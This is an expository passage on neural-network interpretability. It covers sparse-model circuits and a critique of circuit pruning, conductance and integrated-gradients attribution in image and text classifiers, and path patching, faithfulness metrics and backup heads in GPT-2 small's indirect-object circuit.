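This is a complete trace for the second neuron. Its cause is the kind of mark that opened the string, and its effect is to raise the logit of the matching closing mark. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. A node is a neuron, an attention channel or a place where a layer reads from or writes to the stream, and an edge is a single nonzero weight. The two neurons and two attention channels have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. In a dense model of the same width, a single neuron would have thousands of connections.

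Gao and colleagues tested the simplification that the query is constant. On all their training data, fixing the query at one value raised the model's loss by 0.000026 per token, while removing it raised the loss by 0.000147. A constant therefore preserves most of the query's effect on loss, even outside the task.

They also ran two kinds of ablation test. When they held everything outside a circuit at its average, the model still performed the task, which shows that the circuit is sufficient under those conditions. Ablating only the circuit's parts made performance much worse, so the model cannot easily do without the circuit.

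A second circuit, which determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two, led to predictions about the full model. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a later head tests whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. The average depends on the length of the text as well as the depth of the brackets. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but 0.02 over 100, which is less than the 0.1 that one opening bracket gives over 10.

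Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. It also closed a simple list with two brackets when a comment before the list contained an unmatched opening bracket. Dense models of similar ability also failed on very long lists. This suggests that they use a similar method, though it does not show that they have the same circuit.

The team chose three circuits to interpret by hand because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. The bracket circuit's main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the parts the team left out of its description have another 1,217. The researchers doubted that anyone could find this circuit from the weights without examples of the task. For more complex tasks, concepts were often still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

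### The cost in capability

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability, partly because graphics processors multiply solid blocks of numbers much faster than scattered ones. When Gao and colleagues kept the total number of parameters constant, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger with the same number of nonzero weights made the circuits smaller and the predictions better. They had not gone beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

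They therefore tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate activations between the two models at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model's probability of closing with a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. The results are preliminary, and both experiments used a dense model with only four layers.

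### Whether pruning finds the model's own mechanism

In 2026, a researcher replicated the main results on models trained on short stories. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits than dense ones, and the circuits looked interpretable. But pruning could also produce a circuit for something the model had never learned. One task was to continue a sentence with "he" or "she" to match a name. The researcher changed the correct answers to "is" after male names and "when" after female ones, which makes no sense in English. Pruning still found a circuit that was right more than 95% of the time, though it used about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task.

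Pruning could also change a unit's role. One attention head read mainly from the name in the full model but equally from every word in a pruned circuit. The circuit worked only because the remaining values were large at names and tiny elsewhere. Another node distinguished questions from statements after pruning but not before. A description of these units based on the pruned circuit would include causes and effects that the units do not have in the full model.

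A further experiment tested how the circuits generalise. The model had to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first of two people in a sentence. Every sentence used for pruning contained one man and one woman, so the model could choose correctly either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. When both people had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, so it can't have relied on the second rule. The researcher ran pruning 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the required loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability close to zero when the genders matched, as the second rule would.

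Normalization helps explain why a small circuit can perform so well. The model rescales the residual stream before computing the logits. Pruning shrinks the stream, so the rescaling amplifies whatever remains, and a few nodes that originally contributed little can determine the answer. When the researcher kept the full model's rescaling, the circuits became much larger. They also generalised better in the larger of two models, but worse in the smaller one.

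Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits fall short of a stricter standard, causal scrubbing. Under that standard, the result must stay the same when a part that supposedly doesn't matter takes any value it has on ordinary data, not just its average. They defended using averages by arguing that disturbing a part that does matter should harm performance much more often than help it. This argument is reasonable for a circuit proposed in advance, but it is weaker here because pruning selects circuits by how well they perform under ablation, and so favours the rare cases in which the disturbance helps. One suggested remedy is to ablate random or deliberately unfavourable subsets of the other parts, so that a circuit cannot depend on one particular combination of ablations.

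The replication does not apply directly to every circuit in the original work. It replaced ablated activations with zero because this produced smaller circuits. The researcher suspects that using averages would have produced more faithful circuits, but that even choosing a pronoun would then take around 100 nodes. The replication also tests the pruning method, not sparse training itself. The bracket circuit has independent support because it correctly predicted mistakes that the unpruned model makes. The 16-fold difference in size has no such support, since it is a difference between pruned circuits, and a stricter method might enlarge those in sparse and dense models by different amounts.

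## Attribution passed through the filters of an image classifier

InceptionV1 applies the same weights to every image, so the weights alone do not show how much a particular prediction depended on a given unit. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) proposed a measure of this dependence, called conductance, and tested it on InceptionV1. Conductance extends integrated gradients, a method for scoring a network's inputs that *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* had introduced a year earlier.

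### Adding up gradients from a baseline to an input

The simplest way to score an input is to multiply its value by the gradient of the output with respect to it, but this fails where the output has levelled off. For example, the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x scores zero, even though raising x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

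Integrated gradients avoids this by measuring the change from a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of a signal. For images the usual choice is a black picture. The method follows the straight line from the baseline to the actual input x and takes the gradient at every point. When a fraction α of the line is complete, the input is x′ + α(x − x′). The score for input i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ dα

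where F is the output. On a small step dα, input i changes by (xᵢ − xᵢ′)dα, which changes F by ∂F/∂xᵢ times that amount. Adding this up over all the inputs gives the whole change in F on that step, and adding up the steps gives F(x) − F(x′). The scores therefore sum to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline. This property is conservation, though the papers on integrated gradients call it completeness.

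In the toy network, suppose the baseline is x1 = x2 = 0 and the input is x1 = x2 = 1. Units a and b become active at α = 0.5, and c becomes active at α = 0.75. The gradient of y with respect to x1 is 0 up to the halfway point, −1 for the next quarter of the line and 3 for the last quarter, so x1 scores −0.25 + 0.75 = 0.5. By symmetry x2 also scores 0.5, and the two scores add up to 1, the change in y. This avoids the double counting that comes from removing the inputs one at a time.

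### Splitting the score among hidden units

The inputs affect F through the units of a hidden layer. If uⱼ is the activation of unit j in that layer, the chain rule gives

∂F/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ ∂F/∂uⱼ × ∂uⱼ/∂xᵢ

Putting this into the formula for integrated gradients splits each input's score into one term per unit. The term for unit u is its conductance for input i:

Condᵢ(u) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂u × ∂u/∂xᵢ dα

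Dhamdhere and colleagues use this quantity in two ways. Its values for individual pixels show what the unit responds to in ways that affect the prediction. A pixel can activate the unit and still get no weight, because the factor ∂F/∂u gives no weight to activity that has no effect on the output. The sum over all pixels is the unit's total conductance, which measures how much the unit matters and whether it raises or lowers the output. A filter in InceptionV1 produces one activation at each position in the image, so the researchers add up the conductances of all its positions.

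Conservation also holds for a hidden layer. Summing Condᵢ(u) over all the units in the layer restores the full chain-rule sum inside the integral, which gives IGᵢ. Summing IGᵢ over the inputs then gives F(x) − F(x′). The proof requires every path from the inputs to the output to pass through the layer exactly once, or the chain-rule sum would miss some paths or count them twice.

In the toy network, a and b form such a layer. The total conductance of a is 4, the average slope found in the first section, and each input contributes half of it. The conductance of b is −3, so the two add up to 1. Unit c does not form such a layer on its own, because a and b also feed y directly. Its conductance is 2, and the remaining −1 passes through those direct connections.

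Here the conductances of a and b equal the effects of ablating each one, because no later unit combines them. If a later unit were active only when both a and b were, ablating each in turn would count their joint effect twice, whereas conductance would divide it between them.

### Saturated units

Dhamdhere and colleagues illustrate the advantage over gradient times activation with a network that computes u = 2x and then z = min(u, 1). (The paper has "max", but then the output would not level off.) At x = 1, u is 2 and z is 1, as it is for every x above 0.5. The gradient of z with respect to u is therefore zero, so gradient times activation gives u a score of 0. Conductance integrates from a baseline of x = 0 to x = 1, so it includes the first half of the line, where ∂z/∂u is 1 and ∂u/∂x is 2. This gives u a score of 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the entire output.

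Gradient times activation can also be too large. For unit a in the toy network, it gave 6, while conductance gives 4. Activation alone has a more basic defect as a measure of importance, because it is the same for a and b even though they have opposite effects on y.

### Internal influence

A rival measure came from Leino, Sen and colleagues, in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, who developed it independently at about the same time. Their measure, internal influence, is the average gradient of some quantity with respect to the unit:

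Influence(u) = ∫ ∂f/∂u × P(x) dx

The researcher chooses both f and P. The quantity of interest, f, specifies what to explain, such as the score for "sports car", or that score minus the score for "convertible". The distribution of interest, P, specifies which inputs to average over, such as one photograph, all the photographs of a class, or all the points on the line from a black image to a photograph.

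Leino and colleagues applied this to VGG16, another image classifier. The unit with the most influence on "sports car" rather than "convertible" usually responded to the car's roof. They also made a detector for a single class by keeping only the units in one layer that most influenced that class, both positively and negatively. This reduced network recognised 71% of chainsaws, compared with 14% for the full network and 21% for a reduced network whose units they chose by activation. The other four classes they list showed the same order, with no false positives in any case. However, they tried many combinations of sizes and kept the best, which favours the reduced networks.

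Dhamdhere and colleagues object that internal influence can have the wrong sign. Suppose a hidden unit computes −x and the output copies it. When x goes from 0 to 1, the output goes from 0 to −1. The unit is the only one in its layer, so it should get credit for the whole change of −1, which is its conductance. But its internal influence is +1, because the gradient of the output with respect to the unit is 1 everywhere.

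Leino and colleagues answer that the objection assumes conservation. Influence measures sensitivity, and a small increase in this unit would raise the output. Conductance measures the share of a change that went through the unit, and the unit's activation fell. They see no reason for a measure of sensitivity to add up to the output, and point out that cooperative game theory, which also divides credit among participants, has a well-known index that does not conserve the total. They add that integrated gradients may depend on how the network behaves on inputs unlike any it would normally receive. The method does not rule out such inputs, although a half-darkened photograph is not necessarily one. Averaging over real photographs avoids this problem.

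The reply settles the example, since +1 and −1 are correct answers to different questions. It also means that internal influence alone does not measure how much a unit added to a given prediction. A unit that is off for the baseline, the photograph and every image in between has zero conductance but can have a large influence.

### Switching filters off in InceptionV1

Dhamdhere and colleagues compared four measures on InceptionV1, using filters from nine hidden layers. For internal influence, they averaged over the line from the baseline to the image, so their results do not cover the other distributions that Leino and colleagues proposed.

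They took 100 ImageNet images and used the logit of the network's top-ranked label. For each image, they selected the ten filters with the highest conductance, switched each one off separately, and recorded how far the logit fell. They repeated this with the other measures. The table gives the correlation between each measure and the fall in the output, for InceptionV1 and for a text classifier. It also shows how well the selected filters predict an image's class.

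| Measure | Correlation with ablation, InceptionV1 | Correlation with ablation, text classifier | Class accuracy with 5 filters | Class accuracy with 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 | 46.5% | 60.5% |
| Internal influence | 0.487 | −0.43 | 48.5% | 72.5% |
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 | 0.99 | 56.9% | 84.4% |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 | 68.9% | 87.8% |

Gradient times activation predicted the effects of ablating filters better than conductance did. Dhamdhere and colleagues discount this result because switching off one filter at a time is much like computing a gradient with a large step, so the test favours a measure built from the gradient. Their objection is reasonable if the aim is to divide the whole change in output from a black image among the filters. But someone who wants to know what happens when a single filter is switched off has good reason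 to prefer gradient times activation, which also takes less computation. The test is stronger evidence against activation alone, which was almost unrelated to the effect of removing a filter.

They also removed filters together, in order of conductance, until the network's top label changed. This took 3.7 filters on average and never more than 16, and only three of the 100 images needed more than ten. When they instead removed the ten filters with the highest internal influence, the label changed for only five images. The comparison omits gradient times activation, the most important alternative here. A label change can also reflect only a small change in the network's output, because ImageNet has many similar categories and the top two labels may have close scores.

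In the conference version of the paper, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2019) left out the ablation tests and relied on axioms and the class-prediction test. For this test they chose four sets of five ImageNet labels: five kinds of dog, five kinds of boat or ship, and two random sets. They used each measure to select a few filters from about 30 training images per label, trained a simple linear classifier on those filters' activations, and tested it on about 20 other images per label. Conductance did best overall, with its largest lead at five filters, but internal influence was slightly ahead on the boats and ships with 15 filters.

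A filter can help to predict a class even if the network doesn't use it that way, so this test is better evidence of the information in the filters than of their effects. Selecting filters by conductance at least guarantees that they had some calculated effect on the network's answers.

The scores for individual pixels suggest what some of these filters respond to. One in mixed3a has high conductance at patches of glare in photographs of different objects, and one in mixed4c at red regions. A filter selected for meerkats also has high conductance for a titi monkey, apparently because of the eyes. Another, selected for cheeseburgers, seems to respond to the bread-like surface of a bagel. These are a few chosen examples, and the labels are the researchers' impressions.

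### Filters for negation

The text classifier judges whether a sentence expresses a positive or negative opinion. It has 256 filters, each covering three to six words. Across about 4,000 sentences from film reviews, almost every filter had only positive or only negative conductance.

Internal influence had a negative correlation with ablation in this network, so filters with higher influence tended to have the opposite effect from the one their scores indicate. Dhamdhere and colleagues attribute this to scaling factors that conductance includes but internal influence omits. One of these factors comes from the numbers that represent the words, most of which are negative in this network. The reversal in the contrived-looking example with −x and the copied output therefore also occurs in a trained network.

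They then used both forms of conductance to look for negation. In the sentence "this is not good", they found three filters with high total conductance that came mainly from the words "not good". To see whether these filters had the same role elsewhere, they looked for other sentences in which any of the three had high conductance. Many contained a negation or a qualification, such as "if not memorable", but some contained neither. A different set of filters responded to "not bad", and the sentences found using those filters were more consistent, with phrases such as "never boring" and "never fails".

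Dhamdhere and colleagues conclude that the network has filters dedicated to negation. Their evidence shows that these filters contribute to the output on many sentences with negations, but not how many such sentences the filters miss or whether the network would misclassify "not bad" without them. Switching the filters off and checking whether the classification reversed would have been a more direct test.

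### A path through hidden activations

The original way of computing conductance was slow, which is why Dhamdhere and colleagues used only 100 images in their ablation test. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, found a shortcut for total conductance. They moved the sum over inputs inside the integral:

Cond(u) = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂u × [Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∂u/∂xᵢ] dα

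By the chain rule, the expression in brackets is du/dα, the rate at which the unit's activation changes as the input moves along the line. Therefore

Cond(u) = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂u × du/dα dα

A computer can estimate this by dividing the line into steps, multiplying the gradient at each step by the change in the unit's activation since the previous step, and adding up the results. The formula no longer includes the individual inputs, so the shortcut gives a unit's importance but not the pixels it responds to.

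The formula also shows that total conductance is integrated gradients applied to the hidden layer, but along a path that is usually curved. As the image brightens linearly from black, the hidden activations can change at varying rates, switch on suddenly or decrease. A simpler method would treat the hidden activations as inputs and integrate along a straight line between their starting and final values.

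Dhamdhere and colleagues show why integrating along a straight line through the hidden activations gives inconsistent scores. Let u₁ = x₁², u₂ = x₂ and F = √u₁ × u₂, so that F is x₁x₂ when the inputs are not negative. From (0, 0) to (1, 1), integrated gradients gives x₁ a score of 1/2. u₁ depends only on x₁, and no other hidden unit depends on x₁, so u₁ should also get 1/2. The straight line gives it 1/3 (the paper prints 2/3), while conductance gives it 1/2.

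Shrikumar and colleagues tested conductance on a network that recognises handwritten digits. They reset a tenth of the neurons in a layer to their baseline activations all at once and compared the change in the output with the sum of those neurons' scores. Conservation guarantees a match only if every neuron in the layer is reset. Conductance was no more accurate in this test than the gradient times the difference from the baseline activation. DeepLIFT, an older method that passes differences from a baseline backwards through the layers, was many times faster, and its average error was 8% lower in the first convolutional layer and 43% lower in the second.

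Slow computation continued to affect comparisons. A NeurIPS (2020) reviewer of a newer method, Neuron Shapley, objected that its developers had used 25,000 images for their own method and only 100 for conductance, and pointed them to the faster formula. Researchers have since applied integrated gradients to neurons in language models.

Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, calculated average conductance over a whole training set for ResNet-152, a much deeper image classifier. They then set neurons to zero in order of their scores. In an early convolutional layer, starting with the highest-scoring neurons quickly destroyed the network's accuracy, while starting with the lowest-scoring ones did less harm than removing neurons at random. In a layer near the output, the order hardly mattered. They suggest that importance is spread evenly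 there because the network must distinguish 1,000 categories. When they ranked neurons by their conductance for lemons only, the order in both layers affected how well the network recognized lemons.

They also combined the two uses of conductance by summing it over only the pixels in one part of an image. In a photograph with two traffic lights, they ranked neurons by the conductance from the light on the right. After they removed the top 1%, most of the attribution moved to the light on the left, and the network's confidence rose from 0.981 to 0.996. Removing the top 1% by conductance from the whole image scattered the attribution and lowered the confidence to 0.939. The first group of neurons therefore seems to have been specific to one light and not to traffic lights in general, although this evidence comes from a single image.

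### The choice of baseline

Each of these scores depends on a baseline, and changing the baseline can completely change the description of a unit. In the toy network, a baseline of x1 = x2 = 0 splits the conductance of unit a equally, with 2 from each input. If the baseline is x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, the activation of a still rises from 0 to 1 and its total conductance stays at 4. But x1 no longer changes, so all 4 comes from x2. By the per-input score, a now responds only to x2, even though its weights on the two inputs are equal.

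With a black baseline, black pixels do not change in value along the line from baseline to image, so they score zero for every unit, whatever they contribute to the picture. Lundstrom and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises a blackbird, where the black pixels may be the important ones.

One remedy is to average the scores from a black and a white baseline. Another is to use many training images as baselines, on the grounds that solid black and white pictures are unlike anything in the training data. A third is to use blurred or noisy images. With several baselines, conservation holds for the averaged scores, which add up to the output minus the average output over the baselines. The choice of baseline also determines what the photograph is compared with, which is no picture at all for a black baseline and other photographs for a set of training images.

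### What the uniqueness proofs establish

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* defends integrated gradients with axioms, on the grounds that experiments cannot easily distinguish a bad attribution method from a network that behaves strangely. One axiom, sensitivity, requires that if the baseline and the input differ in one variable and produce different outputs, that variable must get a nonzero score. Gradients fail this test when the output has levelled off. Implementation invariance requires that two networks with the same output for every input get the same scores, which DeepLIFT can violate. The remaining axioms include conservation, linearity, which requires that the scores for a weighted sum of two networks be the weighted sum of their scores, and a rule that any variable the function ignores must score zero.

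Many methods other than integrated gradients satisfy these conditions, because the path from the baseline to the input doesn't have to be straight. In the toy network, raising x1 to 1 before raising x2 attributes the whole change in y to x2, and the opposite order attributes it all to x1, so the scores add up to the change in y either way. The paper claims that any method satisfying implementation invariance, linearity, conservation and the rule for ignored variables must add up gradients along some path. It then selects the straight path by requiring interchangeable variables with equal values to have equal scores.

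Attributions can also be averaged over several paths, as the paper acknowledges. The Shapley–Shubik method from economics, for example, averages over every order in which the inputs could change. For F = min(x₁, x₂), a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley–Shubik method gives each 1/2, because the output stays at zero until both have risen.

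The proof that only path methods qualify comes from economic work on dividing the cost of a project, where greater demand never lowers the cost and nobody pays a negative share. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that neural networks don't satisfy either restriction, and that the claim is false without them. They take the claim to be about paths on which no variable reverses direction. Their counterexample is F = x₁x₂ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 0), scored along a path that raises x₂ to 1, then raises x₁ to 1, and then lowers x₂ back to 0. The output rises by 1 while x₁ changes and falls by 1 while x₂ returns to 0, so the scores are 1 and −1. These add up to the correct change of zero and satisfy the other axioms, but no path without a reversal could give a negative score, because F never falls when either variable rises.

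To repair the claim, Lundstrom and colleagues add an axiom that forbids negative scores whenever the output cannot fall as the inputs move from the baseline towards their actual values. For smooth networks, the only methods that satisfy all the axioms are averages over paths along which no input reverses direction. With an extra technical condition, the result extends to networks with ReLUs. Many paths still qualify. Lundstrom and colleagues note that the straight line is not the only single path that treats interchangeable variables equally; its main advantage over the others is simplicity.

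The case for conductance is weaker. Dhamdhere and colleagues prove that a hidden-layer method satisfying their axioms must average over paths through the activations. They also prove that no single fixed path will be consistent with integrated gradients at the inputs, so the path must depend on the layers below, as it does in conductance. But they acknowledge that proving conductance unique would require another axiom. The axiom that repairs the result for inputs would not always suit hidden units, because a unit's activation can rise and then fall as the image brightens, so conductance may follow a path that reverses direction.

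Leino and colleagues also prove a uniqueness theorem, theirs for internal influence. One of their axioms requires an input's score in a linear model to equal its coefficient, whereas conservation requires the score to equal the coefficient times the change in the input. The theorems do not contradict each other, because they start from different ideas of what a score should measure. The axioms for integrated gradients and conductance do not determine the baseline, so two researchers can accept all of them and still give the same filter different scores for the same photograph.

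## Attention heads that complete a sentence with the right name

A black picture can stand for the absence of a photograph, but a sentence has no obvious equivalent. For a baseline, researchers who study language models often use a second sentence that differs from the first in the detail they want to explain. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used such pairs in *Interpretability in the Wild* to trace how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The units they studied are the model's 144 attention heads, twelve in each of its twelve layers.

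### The task and its baseline

Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives something, so researchers call the task indirect object identification. A simple way to solve it is to find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects. They measured the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated name, here "Mary" minus "John". This difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

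Each baseline sentence uses the same template with three unrelated names, such as Gary, Nora and Naomi. The model should still predict a name at the end, but no name appears twice, so nothing identifies the recipient. Replacing a head's activation with its activation on the baseline sentence therefore removes information about which name is repeated, while keeping the information that a name should come next.

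### Activation patching and causal mediation

The simplest use of such a pair is activation patching. The researcher runs the model on both sentences, then reruns it on the original with one head's activation copied from the baseline sentence. Every later component can respond to the copied activation, so the change in the logit difference is the head's total effect.

The reasoning comes from causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable, or mediator. For example, a drug might affect a patient's health directly and also cause headaches that lead the patient to take aspirin, which has its own effect. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied this method to gender bias in language models, with a change to the text as the cause and a neuron or attention head as the mediator.

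After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When Vig and colleagues changed "nurse" to "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. Let y(text, z) be the ratio for a given text when the mediator has activation z. The three effects are then

Total effect = y(man, z_man) / y(nurse, z_nurse) − 1
Natural direct effect = y(man, z_nurse) / y(nurse, z_nurse) − 1
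Natural indirect effect = y(nurse, z_man) / y(nurse, z_nurse) − 1

The total effect here is 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. The direct effect is the result of changing the word while holding the mediator at its original activation, and the indirect effect is the result of changing only the mediator. On another set of sentences, changing ten heads of GPT-2 small together had as much effect as changing all 144.

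In these formulas, "direct" and "indirect" describe the word's effect, not the head's. The word's indirect effect through a head includes any resulting changes in later heads, so it corresponds to the head's total effect. Finding the head's direct effect requires a second technique that prevents those changes.

### Path patching

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching for this purpose. It measures one head's effect on a chosen receiver, which is either the final residual stream or the query, key or value input of a later head. The procedure has three steps.

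1. Run the model on the original sentence and on the baseline sentence, and record all the activations.
2. Run the original sentence again. Give the chosen head its activation from the baseline sentence, and freeze every other head at its activation from the original sentence. Recompute the MLP layers and the normalization, and record the value that the receiver would now have.
3. Run the original sentence one last time, with the chosen head back to normal and the receiver set to the recorded value. Recompute everything after the receiver, and compare the logit difference with its original value.

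Freezing in the second step blocks every route through another head. Routes through MLP layers stay open, so "direct" here means only that the effect passes through no other attention head. In the toy network, keeping c fixed isolated the direct effect of a in the same way.

### From the output back to the repeated name

Wang and colleagues started at the logits and worked backwards. With the final residual stream as the receiver, only a few late heads had a large effect. Replacing the activations of heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head, both counted from zero) sharply lowered the logit difference. At the end of the sentence, these heads gave the correct name 59% of their attention on average, and the more attention a head gave to a name, the more it raised that name's logit. To check that these heads, which they called Name Movers, copy names in general, the researchers calculated what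 each head would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Heads 10.7 and 11.10, the Negative Name Movers, also attend to names but lower the logits of the names they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

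The next receiver was the Name Movers' queries, which help determine where those heads attend. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 affected the logit difference through these queries. They attend to the second "John", and replacing their activations made the Name Movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". Wang and colleagues named them S-Inhibition heads, where S stands for subject. They affect the output mainly by changing where other heads attend, so their direct effect on the logits would be a poor guide to their role.

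Their output could identify John by name or by position. To separate these two signals, the researchers patched in activations from sentences that changed only one of them. Reversing the position signal lowered the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" from 3.55 to −0.99, while reversing the name signal lowered it only to 1.77. Reversing both lowered it to −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". The position signal appears to encode the distance between the two occurrences of "John", since adding words at the start of the sentence made no difference.

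The position signal comes from two kinds of earlier heads, both active at the second "John". Duplicate Token heads attend to the first "John". Induction heads attend to the word after it, which Previous Token heads make possible by copying information about each word to the next position. Replacing the position signal in the Duplicate Token and Induction heads lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as replacing it in the S-Inhibition heads. Changing the repeated name but not its position had less than 8% of that effect.

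The table gives the role of each class of heads and the logit difference that remained when Wang and colleagues removed that class from the circuit. They had already ablated all the heads outside the circuit. Before they removed any class, the circuit's logit difference was 2.62.

| Class | Number of heads | Reads | Writes | Logit difference without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2 | first "John", from the next word | information about "John" | 1.31 |
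| Duplicate Token | 3 | first "John", from the second | position of the first "John" | 0.60 |
| Induction | 4 | word after the first "John", from the second "John" | position of the first "John" | 0.97 |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | second "John", from the end | signal to avoid the first "John" | 0.24 |
| Name Mover | 3 | "Mary", from the end | higher logit for "Mary" | 2.11 |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | names, from the end | lower logit for those names | 4.07 |

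Eight more heads, discussed below, bring the circuit to 26. If the model finds the answer by eliminating the repeated name, as this account holds, then repeating the other name should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final sentence, and the model then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, the model preferred the wrong name 0.4% of the time. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

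### Faithfulness and completeness

To test a circuit C, Wang and colleagues ran it with every head outside it set to its average activation over baseline sentences from the same template. F(C) is the average logit difference under these conditions, and F(M) is that of the full model. Their measure of faithfulness is the gap

|F(M) − F(C)|

The circuit of 26 heads came within 0.46 of the model's logit difference of 3.56, keeping 87% of it. The MLP layers remained intact in this test. Knocking out all the MLP layers except the first reverses the model's preference, so the 26 heads do not perform the task alone.

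A circuit can be faithful and still omit much of what the model uses. Suppose a model contains two identical mechanisms and needs only one of them. Either one passes the faithfulness test, although an account that mentions only one is missing half the machinery. Wang and colleagues therefore required the circuit and the model to remain similar when both lose the same heads. For every set K of heads in the circuit, the incompleteness score

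|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. There are too many sets to test them all. The scores were small for random sets and for whole classes of heads, but a search that chose heads one at a time to make the score as large as possible found sets with scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The circuit is therefore incomplete, and these sets mix heads from several classes, so they give little indication of what is missing.

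A smaller circuit of 13 heads had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1. It left out the Negative Name Movers, the eight extra heads, two of the Induction heads and one Duplicate Token head. Judged by faithfulness alone, it would have been the better explanation, but knocking out random sets of heads or whole classes of heads easily showed that it was incomplete.

Later work mostly uses simpler, normalized scores. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* defines faithfulness by the formula below, where m is the measure of behaviour and ∅ is the model with every unit under study ablated. The completeness score is the same formula applied to what remains after ablating the circuit.

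Faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))
Completeness = (m(M without C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

The ideal scores are 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness. This version of completeness tests only one of the many sets K that Wang and colleagues had in mind, the whole circuit.

A circuit can fail even this easier test when its faithfulness is high. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) searched for circuits of neurons behind 16 predictions of a story-writing model and scored them by ratios of the predicted word's probability. With 20 neurons, 14 circuits reproduced at least 95% of that probability. But only 11 were complete enough that ablating them reduced the probability to a fifth or less, which suggests that other neurons supported the same words.

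### Heads that compensate

Wang and colleagues discovered such redundancy when they knocked out all three Name Movers in the full model. They expected the task to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated the path patching with those three heads still knocked out and found other heads that now raised the correct name's logit. They called the eight strongest Backup Name Movers. Four of these behave much like ordinary Name Movers. The other four vary more, and two of them copy both names equally.

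In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the compensation again. Removing the three Name Movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Freezing the backups at their original outputs, so they could not respond, lowered the logit difference by another 0.57. Removing the Name Movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

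An ablation that lets later heads respond can therefore make an important head look unimportant. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) measured this for single heads by patching in both directions. Replacing Name Mover 9.9's activation on the original sentence with its activation on the baseline sentence lowered the logit difference by only 0.294. The reverse replacement, made while the model processed the baseline sentence, raised it by 2.575, almost nine times as much. The gap of −2.281 is an interaction effect, the part of a head's measured effect that depends on the state of the rest of the model. In the original sentence, the other heads already have the information they need to produce "Mary", so 9.9 adds little.

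The second direction, patching into the baseline sentence, also misses some heads in the circuit. A Duplicate Token head has almost no effect when it alone receives its original activation, because its signal is useful only if later heads are also processing the original sentence. Patching into the original sentence ranks all nine Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token heads among the top 26, while patching into the baseline sentence ranks only one of them there, and neither ranking recovers the whole circuit.

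Backups can also be hard to find, because a fully dormant one, such as d in the toy network, can look the same as an irrelevant unit until the unit it compensates for is removed. Gong and colleagues prove that a unit's activation, gradient and individual ablation effect in the intact model are sometimes not enough to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant unit.

Their method ablates each head once with the Name Movers present and once without them, then ranks heads by how much larger the effect is without them. A documented backup ranked above another head chosen at random 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, so the backups are specific to the Name Movers. Adding the method's top eight heads to a circuit without backups reduced its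 incompleteness score, measured with the Name Movers removed, from 0.47 to 0.24.

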